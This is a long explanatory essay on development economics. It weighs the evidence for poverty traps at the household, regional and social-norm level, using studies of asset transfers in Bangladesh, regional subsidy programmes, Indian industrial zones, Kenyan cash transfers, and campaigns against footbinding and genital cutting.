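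When Karlan and colleagues used plain taka, or added 10,000, 100 or 1 taka instead, the curve no longer crossed the diagonal. In plain taka, women at every starting level had more on average after four years. Karlan and colleagues think adding 100 taka is reasonable because even the poorest farm household probably owns a few hand tools that a survey would miss. Balboni and colleagues later assumed, also reasonably, that each household owned at least the cheapest asset that poor people in its sub-district reported, and the S-shaped curve came back. Two reasonable guesses about what a woman owns when she reports nothing therefore lead to opposite answers, so the position of the curve is poor evidence for or against a threshold.

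The other objection is that whether a woman was above the threshold depended largely on where she lived. Almost every woman received a cow, but the researchers valued it at the local price, which ranged from 7,500 to 12,000 taka. Where a cow cost 10,000 taka, a woman who owned nothing else was above the threshold of 9,309. Where it cost 8,500, she needed another 809 taka of her own. Among the 1,549 women who had reported no assets before the programme, 780 were below the threshold and 769 above it, entirely because of where they lived. Across the whole sample, cow prices explained four times as much about who was above the threshold as the women's own belongings did.

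Cows were cheaper in poorer places. Six of the eight low-price areas were close together in the north of the country, in a region where rivers wash land away. Villages with expensive cows had more electricity and better-educated families. So a woman above the threshold was more likely to live somewhere with good prospects, and the apparent effect of a cart could have been the effect of a better district. When Karlan and colleagues drew separate curves for areas with cheap and expensive cows, the steep part disappeared.

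The long-run gap weakened too. Three households accounted for much of the growth in land, each going from owning none to owning 2 to 5 million taka's worth. Without them, the gap in productive assets was less than half as large and no longer statistically significant, though the gaps in spending and earnings remained. When Karlan and colleagues also allowed for differences between areas with cheap and expensive cows, most of the remaining advantage of being above the threshold disappeared. Their estimates for total assets were too imprecise to rule out either no effect or the original effect.

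One way to test whether place explains the pattern is to look at the villages that had to wait for the programme. Karlan and colleagues found that the poorest households there also gained assets faster where cows were expensive, although nobody had given them one. However, Balboni and colleagues had already found that the households in these villages that a cow would have put above the threshold did no better than the others. Part of the disagreement may again come from the use of logarithms. Place looks like a serious rival explanation, but nobody has proved it yet.

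### When different families share one curve

In *Why do people stay poor?* (May 2026), Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues replied to their critics, arguing mainly that a curve fitted to data from many different families may not describe any of them.

Suppose there are two kinds of family, and neither faces an asset threshold. Both keep four fifths of their wealth each year. The first kind adds 20 a year, so its wealth settles at 100. The second adds 100 a year, perhaps because it has better land, so its wealth settles at 500. Wealthier groups contain more families of the second kind.

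| Wealth this year | Share of families that add 100 | Average wealth next year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 100 |
| 200 | 10% | 188 |
| 300 | 50% | 300 |
| 400 | 90% | 412 |
| 500 | 100% | 500 |

The average family at 200 loses wealth and the average family at 400 gains it, so the curve has a threshold at 300. A donor who relied on that threshold would be disappointed, because a family that adds 20 a year before losses would sink back whether it started at 310 or 290.

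Mixing different kinds of families can also hide a real threshold. Suppose a quarter of the families with a wealth of 200 need 250 to keep a cow, and will therefore have 180 next year. The other three quarters can earn 100 a year without a cow and will have 260. The average rises to 240, so the curve doesn't show that a quarter of the families are trapped.

This argument answers some of the criticism of the original study, but it also removes much of the study's support. If an S-shaped curve is not good evidence for a trap, neither is the one that made the 2022 paper famous, and the exact figure of 9,309 taka means little. Balboni and colleagues now rely more on the comparison with villages that had to wait and on the growing gap over eleven years. They conclude that at least some of the women were trapped but say they cannot tell which ones.

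The test Arunachalam and Shenoy designed rejects a single equilibrium both in areas with cheap cows and in areas with expensive ones when it sorts households into ten equally large groups. When Karlan and colleagues instead used groups that covered equal ranges of wealth, the test did not reject a single equilibrium in either area. Because the result depends on how households are grouped, it is weak evidence for a trap.

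In the World Bank's *The dangers of taking theory too literally*, David McKenzie, Kraay's co-author, finds the poverty-trap theory more believable for isolated herders than for most poor people, who have many ways to earn a living. He also notes that the original curve, taken at face value, has two stable asset levels, at about $410 and $800. Even if the trap is real, it would mostly explain why some very poor women are slightly less poor than others.

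McKenzie thinks that these women's larger disadvantages are their lack of schooling and the place where they live, and that economists should perhaps study "buses and plane tickets" instead of cows. His 2014 review with Kraay described Tongan workers whose incomes rose by 263 per cent within a few months of moving to New Zealand through a visa lottery. Few gifts of livestock have raised incomes as much. But a journey is also an indivisible purchase, so a family that cannot pay the full fare may face a threshold too.

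### How many families are trapped

If families differ, it makes more sense to ask how many are trapped than whether a trap exists. Jee, in *Escaping the Poverty Trap*, combined 27 randomised trials of cash and asset transfers, covering nearly 75,000 households in 17 countries. He estimated what households produce with their assets and how much they consume, then used both to work out where each household was heading, instead of drawing one curve through everyone's wealth.

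He estimates that 59 per cent of households own less than the threshold in their area, but only about 25 per cent of all households are trapped. Some of the others below the threshold are productive or determined enough to cross it without help, often by eating less for a while to save for a cow. The rest earn so little from any asset that they would fall back below the threshold even if a donor raised them above it. If a programme gave every household below the threshold enough to cross it, about 25 of every 59 gifts would change a family's long-run position. The other 34 would either speed up an escape that would have happened anyway or have no lasting effect.

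Jee's thresholds are close to the prices of large purchases. He finds a threshold of $547 in Bangladesh, where a cow cost $488, and one of $974 in Kenya, where a metal roof cost $774. Households just above a threshold were 42 per cent more likely to own a cow than those just below it, but about equally likely to own chickens, which a family can buy one at a time. This supports the idea that large purchases matter, although a family that gets richer for some other reason would also buy a cow.

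His method has to separate ability from luck using only a few years of data for each household. He assumes that a more able family produces proportionally more from any set of assets, which may be reasonable in a village with few kinds of work but is less so in a town. He also makes an assumption about how well a family's past income indicates its ability, which cannot be checked directly. The share of trapped households ranges from 10 to 26 per cent under different versions of the model, so his headline figure is near the top of the range. A substantial minority of poor households may be trapped, but most seem not to be.

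Jee finds that the best policy almost always gives the most to the poorest households, even though families just below the threshold need the least help to cross it, because an extra dollar is worth so much more to the poorest. Simply helping the households that consume least raised welfare by 18 per cent, compared with 23 per cent under the ideal policy. A charity can therefore do a lot of good without knowing where the threshold is.

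In *Poverty traps are rare, but trappedness isn't*, Mengesha, Brouw and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how long a poor household can expect to stay poor, instead of asking whether a trap exists. This can differ widely between countries with the same poverty rate. Suppose that 20 per cent of people are poor in each of two countries. In one, 40 per cent of the poor escape each year and 10 per cent of the non-poor fall into poverty, so a poor household stays poor for two and a half years on average. In the other, 10 per cent escape and 2.5 per cent fall in, and the average is ten years.

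Mengesha and colleagues used twenty years of surveys from 27 European countries and found fourfold differences of this kind between countries with nearly identical rates of deprivation. They also simulated raising the poorest households' income, health, or both. In most countries, raising both reduced the risk of falling back by more than the sum of the separate effects, and in Denmark and Estonia raising income alone had almost no effect. This may help explain why graduation programmes offer more than an asset.

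Governments can use the measure to identify who is stuck in poverty and for how long, but it doesn't show donors whether one large gift would free those people. A family without pasture may stay poor for as long as a family that lacks only a cow. Mengesha and colleagues have also not yet tested the measure in poor countries, where good long-term surveys are scarce.

### Whether the gains last

The dispute over thresholds has not cast doubt on the programmes themselves. Karlan and colleagues reanalysed the Bangladeshi data and confirmed that the programme had large average effects on assets, income and consumption. That result rests on a randomised comparison between villages that received cows early and villages that had to wait.

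The gains have lasted in several places. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Garima Sharma followed a programme of the same kind in West Bengal, India, and found households still better off ten years later. That is impressive for a single gift, but it does not show that the households had been trapped. In the example, a gift to a family with only one equilibrium loses a fifth of its value each year. If it lost a twentieth instead, 60 per cent would remain after ten years, even though the family was still returning to its original equilibrium.

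According to the World Bank post, one of the main reasons for the success in West Bengal was that households took better advantage of chances to move into better-paid jobs, especially by migrating. Perhaps the programme gave them the money or confidence to travel. If so, it helped them overcome an obstacle to migrating rather than the price of an asset such as a cart.

Other trials suggest that the large asset is not always essential. Karlan and colleagues cite one in Ghana in which goats had no long-run effect without the training and other support. In another trial, strong psychological and social support without a lump sum of cash did about as well as the full programme. If a lack of assets were the whole problem, the goats should have worked better and the support worse, unless the goats were worth too little to take anyone over the threshold. The results fit better with the programmes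 also changing what a household can earn from what it has. Such a change in fundamentals can permanently raise a family's equilibrium even if it has only one and there is no threshold to cross.

The gains in Ethiopia faded, possibly because the families had only one equilibrium or because the gift was too small to take them past a threshold. The average result does not distinguish between these explanations.

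A grant programme in Uganda is more informative. The government gave money to groups of young people who wanted to start trades, and after four years they were earning considerably more than similar people who had received nothing. Christopher Blattman, Nathan Fiala and Sebastian Martinez found that after nine years the two groups had converged in employment, earnings and consumption, although the grant holders still owned more. The people without grants had caught up through casual work and small businesses of their own. Most of them were therefore not trapped, and the grant mainly brought forward gains that recipients would have made anyway, though several years of higher income are still worth a lot to a poor person.

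Kraay and McKenzie report that a graduation programme for the very poor in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had no overall effect on income, because new wage jobs appeared at the same time and households outside the programme did equally well. Such programmes are probably most useful where few other opportunities exist, which is also where an asset threshold is most likely.

Even successful programmes leave people poor. Four years after the transfer, women in BRAC's programme earned about seven US cents a day more, which was a large increase relative to their previous earnings but a small amount of money. This may be good value for a charity, but it is much less than advocates of a big push hope for when they aim to end a country's poverty.

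### An experiment on the size of the gift

The most direct way to settle the dispute would be to vary the size of the gift at random and wait ten years. In the example, a family with a threshold at 250 and a family with no pasture would respond very differently:

| Gift | Extra wealth after ten years, with a threshold | Extra wealth after ten years, without one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 11 |
| 140 | 15 | 15 |
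| 160 | 374 | 17 |
| 200 | 379 | 21 |

If there is a threshold, the effect should jump at a certain gift size and change little beyond it, rather than growing in proportion to the gift. Families would have different thresholds, so the jump would be spread over a range of gift sizes, and researchers would need a large sample to see it. They would also have to vary gift sizes within each village. Otherwise, as with the cows, families who received larger gifts might simply live in better places.

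To choose the right sizes, researchers would need to know what poor families could invest in, and Karlan and colleagues think too little is known about this. For a threshold to exist, one cow has to earn more than several smaller animals of the same total value, and there must be no smaller investment, such as a goat or market stall, that would let a family work its way up. They know of no study that lists all the investments available in any one place with their costs, risks and returns. Such a survey would be laborious, but it could show where a threshold is plausible before anyone pays for a trial.

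Balboni and colleagues want long-run data from the many trials of the past twenty years, including data on households, and preferably whole areas, that received nothing. These data are cheaper to collect than running a new trial, and they could help identify which families are trapped, which have a single, low equilibrium, and which have just had a bad year. Until then, a charity with a fixed budget has to choose under uncertainty. Where there is little work besides herding animals or daily wage labor, one large gift to each family is probably the better choice. Near a town with many kinds of work, smaller gifts to more families probably lose little, and some of the money might do more good if spent on bus fares.

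## Can a temporary push move a whole region?

A government can spend heavily on a poor region for some years and then stop. As with single families, the question is whether the region will keep growing or slip back. Several governments have tried this, and economists have followed the results for decades.

Lasting gains do not prove that a region was in a trap. Suppose a government builds dams and roads in a poor valley and subsidises factories there, and the valley still has extra factory jobs thirty years after the subsidies end. The dams and roads improved the valley's fundamentals, so it would have gained from them even if it had only one possible equilibrium. The factories may also have moved from other valleys, in which case the country as a whole gained little. Good evidence of an escape from a trap therefore has to show that the gains outlasted the spending, were larger than better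 fundamentals can explain, and were not matched by equal losses in other regions.

### Cheap power in Tennessee

In 1933 Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority to modernise the valley, then among the poorest parts of the United States. The authority built dams, roads and a 650-mile canal, and sold cheap electricity to attract factories. The federal government gave it about $20 billion in all (in 2000 dollars), nearly three quarters of that between 1940 and 1958. In the early 1950s the subsidy per household was about a tenth of typical household income. In 1959 Congress required the power system to pay for itself, and the subsidy soon became negligible.

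Congress had considered six more authorities on the same model, but political infighting blocked the plan. Kline and Moretti (2013), in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, used counties in those six areas to estimate what would have happened in the valley without the authority. By 1960 the valley had gained jobs in both farming and manufacturing. By 2000 the farm gains had disappeared, but manufacturing employment was still growing faster than in the comparison counties, forty years after the subsidies ended. Factories seem to have become more productive near other factories, which would explain why more kept coming.

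From inside the region, this is what a successful big push should look like. But the rest of the country lost factory workers, and Kline and Moretti estimate that it lost as much from having fewer factories close together as the valley gained from having more. Suppose each factory worker produces 100, and a 10 per cent increase in a region's factory workforce raises output per worker there by 2 per cent. One worker moves from a region with 10,000 factory workers to one with 1,000. The smaller region's workforce grows by 0.1 per cent, so output per worker rises by 0.02 per cent, which adds 20 across the region. The larger region's workforce shrinks by only 0.01 per cent, but the fall in output per worker affects ten times as many workers, so the loss there is also 20.

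Moving industry to the valley would have raised national output in this way only if a given percentage increase in factory jobs raised productivity more there than elsewhere. Kline and Moretti found no sign that it did. The dams and roads themselves raised national manufacturing productivity by 0.3 per cent, and Kline and Moretti put the programme's long-run benefits at $23.8 billion and its costs at $17.3 billion.

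The estimates of the Tennessee Valley Authority's local effects are more certain than the national ones. Nobody can observe the United States without the authority, so the national estimates come from a model. Moving jobs from rich places to poor ones can reduce poverty even if the country gains no jobs overall. But the valley's continued growth is not evidence that the country had been in a trap.

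### Forty years of spending in southern Italy

From 1950 to 1992 an Italian state fund, the Cassa per il Mezzogiorno, paid for infrastructure in the country's poor South and subsidised firms that built factories there. It spent about $450 billion in 2010 dollars, 17 times as much as the Tennessee Valley Authority and about six times the South's yearly output in 1950.

*How Big Is the Big Push?* (Cerrato and Filippucci, 2025) compares towns inside 48 industrial development areas with similar southern towns outside them. The towns inside received about €10,000 more per resident over the life of the programme. In 2011, nearly twenty years after it ended, employment there was 28 per cent higher as a result. A second comparison, between towns just north and just south of the fund's boundary, also found lasting gains.

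In the provinces that gained jobs, almost all of the increase was associated with changes in migration, as fewer people left and more arrived. Cerrato and Filippucci found no clear effect on output per worker or on the share of people with a job. Using a model of the two halves of the country, they estimated that the programme raised output in 2011 by 19 per cent in the South, lowered it by 2.7 per cent elsewhere, and raised it by 1.6 per cent in Italy as a whole. Losses elsewhere cancelled about half of the South's gain.

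The estimated benefits were still 1.34 times the costs. But Cerrato and Filippucci calculate that the same money would probably have done more good if it had been spread equally per person across the country, because some of it would have gone to places where the migrants were already more productive.

The persistence of the southern jobs is only weak evidence of a new equilibrium, since roads and ports can easily last twenty years. The regional gap is better evidence. In 1951, income per head in the rest of Italy was twice the South's. The ratio fell to 1.6 by 1971 but was still 1.6 in 1991, although spending had peaked in between. If the South had been just below a threshold, a push of that size should have carried it over. Perhaps no better equilibrium was within reach, or perhaps the money went to the wrong places, because regional governments and local officials had gained more control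 over it in the 1970s, and costs had risen steeply.

### South Korea's heavy industry

From 1973 to 1979, the South Korean government supported shipbuilding, steel, chemicals and other heavy industries with cheap credit, tax breaks and protection from imports. The push lasted only six years, so it is a cleaner test of whether gains last after support ends. Bandiera and colleagues describe two studies of the policy.

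Nathan Lane compared industries before, during and after the support. Output, productivity and exports rose considerably in the favoured industries and stayed higher after the subsidies ended. Industries that bought their products benefited too, and Lane found little evidence that other Korean industries shrank. Jaedo Choi and Younghun Shim found that subsidies for contracts to acquire new technology raised Korean firms' sales and productivity, and that firms were more likely to adopt new technology when others nearby had done so. Their model of the economy, which includes these effects, has more than one long-run outcome, and the subsidies plausibly moved Korea from a poor one to a more industrial one.

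This is the best historical evidence for a national big push, but the claim about equilibria depends on the model. The data cover one country that moved once, while much else about it was changing. Economists also disagree about the data. According to Cerrato and Filippucci, Minho Kim and colleagues found that the drive worsened the allocation of resources within industries and regions, and had no overall effect at that level.

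Bandiera and colleagues suggest that how productive workers were beforehand may determine whether a big push creates new activity or only moves it. When a factory hires a farm worker who had little useful work, the country loses almost no output, but when it hires someone from another factory, the country loses output there. If this is right, results from the United States may understate what a push can achieve in much poorer countries.

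### Industrial zones in India

It is usually hard to tell from studies of this kind whether a region grew because its fundamentals improved or because firms moved together. India offers a better chance to find out, because its state and local authorities have set up about 4,000 industrial zones. In each zone, the government divides land into plots for factories and supplies basic infrastructure. This improves fundamentals, but the zone's opening may also persuade each firm that others will come.

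Garg (2025), in *Can Industrial Policy Overcome Coordination Failures?*, found opening dates for 1,585 of the zones and compared towns and villages that received their first zone with similar ones more than 25 kilometres from any zone. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. Within fifteen years, the zones had increased non-farm employment by about 60 per cent. Jobs also grew in services, although the zones were for manufacturers, and in villages up to 10 or 15 kilometres away.

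To find out how much of this came from firms moving together, Garg went through four steps:

1. Measure how much businesses help one another. A zone for manufacturers should not directly help a shop in a village several kilometres away. If such shops gain workers after a zone opens, they are probably benefiting from the new businesses nearby. Garg estimates that 100 extra non-farm jobs raise productivity by about 3 per cent in the same place, and by half as much one kilometre away.
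2. Work out each region's fundamentals. Once the effect of nearby businesses is known, the rest of a region's success or failure must come from its other conditions, such as its location and infrastructure.
3. Calculate every equilibrium that those fundamentals allow. Ordinary search methods can miss some, so Garg replaced the equations with close approximations whose solutions mathematicians know how to find in full.
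4. Label each equilibrium as low or high, so that regions can be compared. Two equilibria get the same label if a gradual change in fundamentals would turn one into the other without a sudden jump.

Garg could then compare a region's actual employment with what it would have been with the same infrastructure in the low equilibrium. Suppose 100 regions each have 1,000 factory jobs and receive a zone. Better infrastructure alone would raise each region to 1,400 jobs, but eight regions jump to a high equilibrium with 4,000.

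| | Number of regions | Jobs per region before | Jobs per region after | Jobs if the region had stayed low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions that stay low | 92 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Regions that jump | 8 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,400 |
| Average | | 1,000 | 1,608 | 1,400 |

The average region gains 608 jobs, 400 from better fundamentals and 208 from the jumps, so a small number of jumps can account for about a third of the average gain. In the Indian data, Garg also attributes about a third of the zones' effect on non-farm employment, relative to farm employment, to moves between equilibria.

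Garg also reports that zones raised the chance of reaching a high equilibrium within ten years by 38 per cent. That increase is relative to a baseline of 16.16 per cent, so it amounts to about 6 percentage points. For every 100 regions that received a zone while in a low equilibrium, about six escaped that would not have done so otherwise.

Most of the others probably had no better equilibrium to move to. About 79 per cent of Garg's observations were of regions in a low equilibrium, and the region's fundamentals allowed a high one in only 17 per cent of those. In the other 83 per cent, a purely temporary push would have failed, however large. These regions needed better roads, power or access to markets first, and after enough improvement they might have industrialised without a push.

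This is the most direct evidence that coordination failures hold places back, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The number of equilibria depends on how strongly businesses help one another. Garg's estimate of that strength is about 62 on the model's scale, with a standard error of 31, so the true value could plausibly be from almost zero to twice the estimate. If it is near the bottom of that range, most of the apparent traps would disappear, and the zones' effects would come almost entirely from better fundamentals.

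The study also cannot measure how much India as a whole gained. Total population rose in places that received zones, so some workers must have moved there. Garg argues that they are unlikely to have come mainly from the comparison villages, since the sample covers under 2 per cent of India's roughly 600,000 towns and villages. That protects the comparison, but other parts of India may have lost the workers and firms that the zones gained. The zones remained in place, so their effects do not show what would happen if a government withdrew the infrastructure.

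Even so, the Indian results show that a district-scale push can sometimes work, so a country need not modernise all its industries at once. The harder task for advocates of a big push is to find the minority of districts where coordination is what is missing.

### Cash for a whole district

A push can also start with customers. In the shoe-factory argument, firms stay small because the people around them are poor, so giving those people money should make larger firms profitable. GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, tested part of this idea in rural western Kenya with Dennis Egger and colleagues. According to Bandiera and colleagues, each recipient household received about $1,000, or 75 per cent of a year's consumption. In the areas with the most transfers, the money came to more than 15 per cent of local output. The researchers randomly varied which villages received money and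 how many nearby villages did, so they could measure the effect on neighbours as well as recipients.

Households that received nothing gained almost as much in income and consumption as the recipients, because recipients spent their money at local businesses. Prices rose very little. Each dollar transferred raised local income by about $2.50 to $2.80.

Such a large gain without much inflation is surprising, since extra customers usually push up prices. Michael Walker and colleagues attribute it to idle capacity. Many businesses in the area consist of one owner with one machine, and neither is busy all day. A mill that could serve thirty customers a day but has only ten can serve ten more for little more than the cost of fuel. The owner has no reason to raise prices until the mill is nearly full. Walker and colleagues found that idle capacity becomes less common as countries develop and firms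 grow.

The experiment is good news for charities, because an evaluation that counts only the recipients would miss a large part of the benefit. It also confirms that one household's spending raises another's income. A societal trap requires this effect, but the effect must also be strong enough to sustain itself. In the simplest account of a multiplier of 2.5, each dollar of new income leads to 60 cents of further local income, then 36, then about 22, until the effect dies out. An economy can have two equilibria only if, over some range, an extra dollar of income generates at least another dollar, and the Kenyan average is well below that.

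The effect could still last if the mill's owner, now busy all day, buys a second machine and hires somebody. Finding out whether this happens often enough to keep a district richer requires surveys conducted well after the money has been spent.

From 2005 to 2015, the Millennium Villages Project provided villages in ten African countries with better seed and fertiliser, clinics, schools, water and roads, in the hope that these improvements together would lift the villages out of poverty for good. It planned to spend about $6,000 per household. The project did not choose its villages at random, so its results are harder to interpret than the Kenyan ones. Shira Mitchell, Andrew Gelman and colleagues compared the villages with similar ones at the end of the project and found improvements in 30 of 40 outcomes, especially in farming and health, but no significant effect on poverty as measured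 by consumption. The villages met about a third of the project's targets. Edoardo Masset and colleagues evaluated a later site in northern Ghana with surveys before and after, and found no effect on poverty, child mortality or undernutrition.

These results are evidence against the hope that a package of services would start growth that continued by itself. They are weaker evidence against big pushes in general, because a village is small. If its farmers' main problem is a distant market or a lack of factory jobs, improving everything inside the village will not solve it.

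### Can household help free an economy?

Bandiera and colleagues warn against assuming that graduation programmes can free a whole economy by helping enough families, even if those families are poor because they fall below a threshold. They cite Ghatak and Newman's *Inequality Traps in Convex and Convexified Economies* (2025) for the point that household traps are neither necessary nor sufficient for a societal one.

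Household traps can exist without a regional trap, because one family's escape may do nothing for the next. Suppose every family in a district needs a wealth of 250 to keep a cow, and sells its milk in a distant city at a price the district cannot affect. A donor can free the trapped families one at a time, and freeing the fiftieth costs as much as freeing the first. A region can also be trapped without household traps. In the low-wage economy that Ghatak and Newman describe, any family can rise with luck and saving, yet the number of poor families stays the same.

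Ghatak and Newman also show when a single transfer could move that economy. Suppose a person needs a wealth of 100 to start a business, and each business employs nine workers. In a village of 100 people, eight employers would want 72 workers, but 92 people would be looking for work, so wages would stay low. Eleven employers would want 99 workers when only 89 were available, so wages would rise. If the village's total wealth is 800, it can produce at most eight employers, however it is divided. An outside gift of 300 could produce eleven, provided it went to people who would use it to hire and was not spread equally, which would give each person only 3.

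Higher wages then sustain themselves in the model, because workers can leave their children enough to start businesses. A minimum wage can have the same effect without outside money. It raises workers' incomes until enough of their children become employers, and competition for workers then pushes wages above the legal minimum. If the minimum is set too low, the low-wage equilibrium survives. This is a rare theoretical case in which a government could later repeal a rule and keep its benefits, unless a new shock pushed the economy back. Ghatak and Newman say that their example with two equilibria uses a small part of the possible range of conditions, and that nobody has shown how common such traps are.

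The two kinds of trap may often reinforce each other, partly because poor families buy little. Bandiera and colleagues describe two other links. Talented people who cannot afford training or a move to the city end up in casual work, so firms have fewer good managers and workers to choose from. Landowners who can always find cheap labour have little reason to invest in better methods.

There is some evidence that helping the poorest raises local wages. In Bangladesh, the BRAC programme gave cows to the poorest women, who then did less casual work for others. Wages rose by about 10 per cent for women in the same villages who had received nothing. In villages still waiting for the programme, each extra day of unexpected flooding cut casual wages by about 4 per cent, but wages did not fall in this way where women had received cows. India's rural employment guarantee, which offers public work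 to poor households, had a similar effect on wages. After a reform improved the scheme, the earnings of beneficiary households rose by 14 per cent, and 86 per cent of their income gains came from work outside it, because private employers had to offer more.

Helping some households can clearly help others. This does not show that the poorer situation was an equilibrium of its own, because wages would also rise in an economy with only one equilibrium. If the low wage had been a trap, wages would stay higher after the help stopped instead of falling back.

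Governments may be part of another loop. Firms collect income tax from their employees for the state, so a country with few firms raises little revenue and cannot build the roads and power lines that firms need. A donor who paid for this infrastructure for long enough might start a process that the country could then finance itself. Bandiera and colleagues raise this as a possibility for future research.

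### A test that could settle the question

Governments will keep opening industrial zones, and they could learn much more from them at little extra cost. A government with 200 possible sites could choose at random which ones open first. Some could receive roads and power, some a coordination scheme without new infrastructure, some both, and some neither for the time being. The coordination scheme might promise firms compensation if too few others arrive, or hold meetings at which they commit to invest on the same date. If coordination alone produced jobs that remained after the guarantee expired, better fundamentals would be an unlikely explanation. Garg's estimates suggest that only about 17 of every 100 poorly industrialised regions could respond to a temporary push, so researchers should first use a similar method to choose sites where a high equilibrium seems possible. Otherwise, including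 the other 83 would make the average effect much smaller and harder to detect.

Researchers could test whether cash transfers have a threshold effect by varying the share of households that receive them. They could give $1,000 to each of one tenth of the households in some districts, one third in others and nearly all in the rest. If there were only ordinary spillovers, the gains would grow fairly steadily with the amount given. A threshold would produce a jump, and the districts above it would still be richer ten years after the last payment. Researchers would also have to record where new workers and firms came from, and keep the districts far enough apart that one did not draw customers from another.

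The main obstacle to testing this is the number of districts needed. An experiment on families can include thousands of them, but in an experiment on districts, each district is only one observation, however many people live there. Giving $1,000 to every household in 50 districts of 10,000 households would cost $500 million. That is far more than research budgets usually allow, though it is about a thousandth of what Italy spent on the South.

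## Do harmful norms and corruption collapse once enough people stop?

Any threshold in a social custom should cost less to cross than one in industry, because people can give up a custom without building a railway or a factory. If families follow a harmful custom only because their neighbours do, a campaign that persuades enough of them to stop together could end it for good. Campaigners have applied this reasoning to genital cutting and child marriage, and economists have applied it to child labour and corruption.

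### Footbinding and the marriage market

For about a thousand years, Chinese families bound their daughters' feet from the age of six or eight, bending the toes under the sole. The practice was extremely painful, killed some girls and left many women largely housebound. The Manchu emperors banned it in 1665, with harsh penalties, but the ban failed. More than two centuries later, the custom ended within a generation. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share with bound feet, presumably among girls who had just reached the age for binding, fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919.

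In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, Mackie (1996) argues that a coordination trap explains why footbinding persisted and then ended suddenly. Parents who disliked footbinding still did it because men would not marry women with natural feet. He thinks the same trap sustains infibulation, the most severe form of female genital cutting, in which the cutter removes tissue and closes most of the wound.

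In a simple model, a marriage is worth 100 to a family, and the pain, illness and medical bills from cutting a daughter amount to a loss of 40. Families meet at random, and a marriage succeeds only if both families follow the same practice.

| Share of families that cut | A family that cuts expects | A family that does not cut expects |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 0 |
| 75% | 35 | 25 |
| 70% | 30 | 30 |
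| 69% | 29 | 31 |
| 0% | – | 100 |

When everyone cuts, a family that stops alone sees its payoff fall from 60 to 0. Once more than 30 per cent have stopped, cutting becomes the worse choice, and the rest follow. If families learn that the harm is 80 rather than 40, the threshold falls from 30 to 10 per cent.

Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, reason similarly about child marriage, child labour and other practices. In their example, a campaign that persuades 25 of 100 families leaves all 100 worse off because many matches fail, while one that persuades 31 eventually raises every family's payoff from 60 to 100. They concede that nobody knows the threshold in advance.

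The Chinese reformers limited the early losses through societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet, so members' children could marry one another. The reformers also publicised the harm and pointed out that no other country bound women's feet. In Mackie's account, the pledges created a group large enough to benefit its own members, and the publicity then lowered the threshold until that group was large enough to lead everyone else to stop. One society, founded in 1897, eventually had 300,000 members.

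Mackie also cites a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students. About 60 per cent of the women wanted to abolish genital cutting, but 66 per cent planned it for their own daughters. This pattern fits a coordination trap, although some students may have given the answer they thought was expected. Villages in Senegal, starting with Malicounda, later devised similar pledges without knowing of his theory, and Mackie reports that the pledge in Malicounda succeeded. It is hard to know how much the pledge contributed without similar villages for comparison.

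The anthropologist Hill Gates explains the end of footbinding differently. She found that it was most common where girls could do seated work, such as making cloth at home, and that it declined as cheap factory goods displaced that work. Almost none of the people she surveyed recalled any campaign against it. Mackie replies that campaigns may have influenced villagers indirectly, and that other customs affecting women changed much more slowly. For example, parents still chose the spouse in 54 per cent of urban marriages between 1900 and 1938.

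The speed of the change cannot settle this dispute, because cheap cloth may have reduced the value of binding until the bad equilibrium disappeared, which would also have ended the practice suddenly. Better evidence would come from comparing districts with the same kinds of work, some with an active society and some without.

### Villages in between

The model predicts that families who marry one another will either all cut their daughters or all stop. Efferson, Vogt and colleagues published a test of this in 2015, using 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Parents may not answer questions about cutting honestly, so the researchers photographed the feet of about 2,300 girls starting school. Families there put henna on a young girl's feet only when she is cut, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. Doctors also asked each girl during a routine examination whether she had been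 cut.

In one of the 45 communities, every girl had undergone cutting. Rates in the other 44 were spread between the extremes, with no gap between villages that cut and villages that did not. This could still fit the theory if each village contained two separate marriage circles. But when the researchers asked 2,458 adults whether their family would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice, some in every community said yes and some said no. A more elaborate version of the model that allowed for these differences and for separate circles still predicted cutting rates near 0 or 100 per cent in each village.

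Efferson and colleagues conclude that the villages as a whole are not stuck in a trap, although some families everywhere said marriage prospects mattered. Religious belief or ideas about femininity could lead a family to continue cutting even if most of its neighbours stopped. In support of this, La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) estimate in *Changing Culture and Norms in Developing Countries* that factors specific to households and individuals accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in cutting in 13 West African countries.

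Some families may also care more than others about what their neighbours do. The economist Lindsey Novak used data on five generations of women in Burkina Faso to estimate how many others would have to stop before each household did. In *Beyond the Tipping Point* (Koldas 2020), she says that some communities have a tipping point, while others have a stable mix of families who stop and families who continue, which can last for decades.

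Suppose that in each of two villages, 20 of 100 families have stopped cutting their daughters. In the first, the other 80 would stop once 40 families had. In the second, the other 80 believe that their religion requires cutting. Counting the families that have stopped would not distinguish the two villages. A public declaration that recruited 20 more families would end the practice in the first village. In the second, it would probably attract only the 20 families that had already stopped, a concern Vogt raised in a University of Zurich announcement of the Sudanese results.

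A trial in 51 communities in rural Bangladesh tested the Tipping Point Initiative, a programme against child marriage. According to La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott, the programme had no statistically significant average effect on behaviour. That is evidence against this programme in these places, though it may have reached too few families to cross a threshold.

### What the neighbours want

People often misjudge how many of their neighbours support a custom. In a survey of married men in Saudi Arabia, more than 80 per cent thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, but over 90 per cent underestimated that support. Those who learned the true figure were substantially more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service.

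*Changing Harmful Norms through Information and Coordination*, by Gulesci, Ferreira and colleagues, compares this kind of correction with a public declaration in Somalia, where 98 per cent of women have undergone genital cutting. At meetings in 141 communities, people voted anonymously on whether to abandon infibulation. In some communities the organisers then announced the result, in others they asked supporters of abandonment to step into a circle on the ground, and in others they did both.

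Announcing the vote reduced infibulation by 39 per cent after two years. Infibulation was already rare among the daughters in the study, at 4 to 5 per cent, so the fall was about two percentage points. The share of daughters who were uncut and whose parents did not plan to cut them rose from 3.6 to about 7 per cent.

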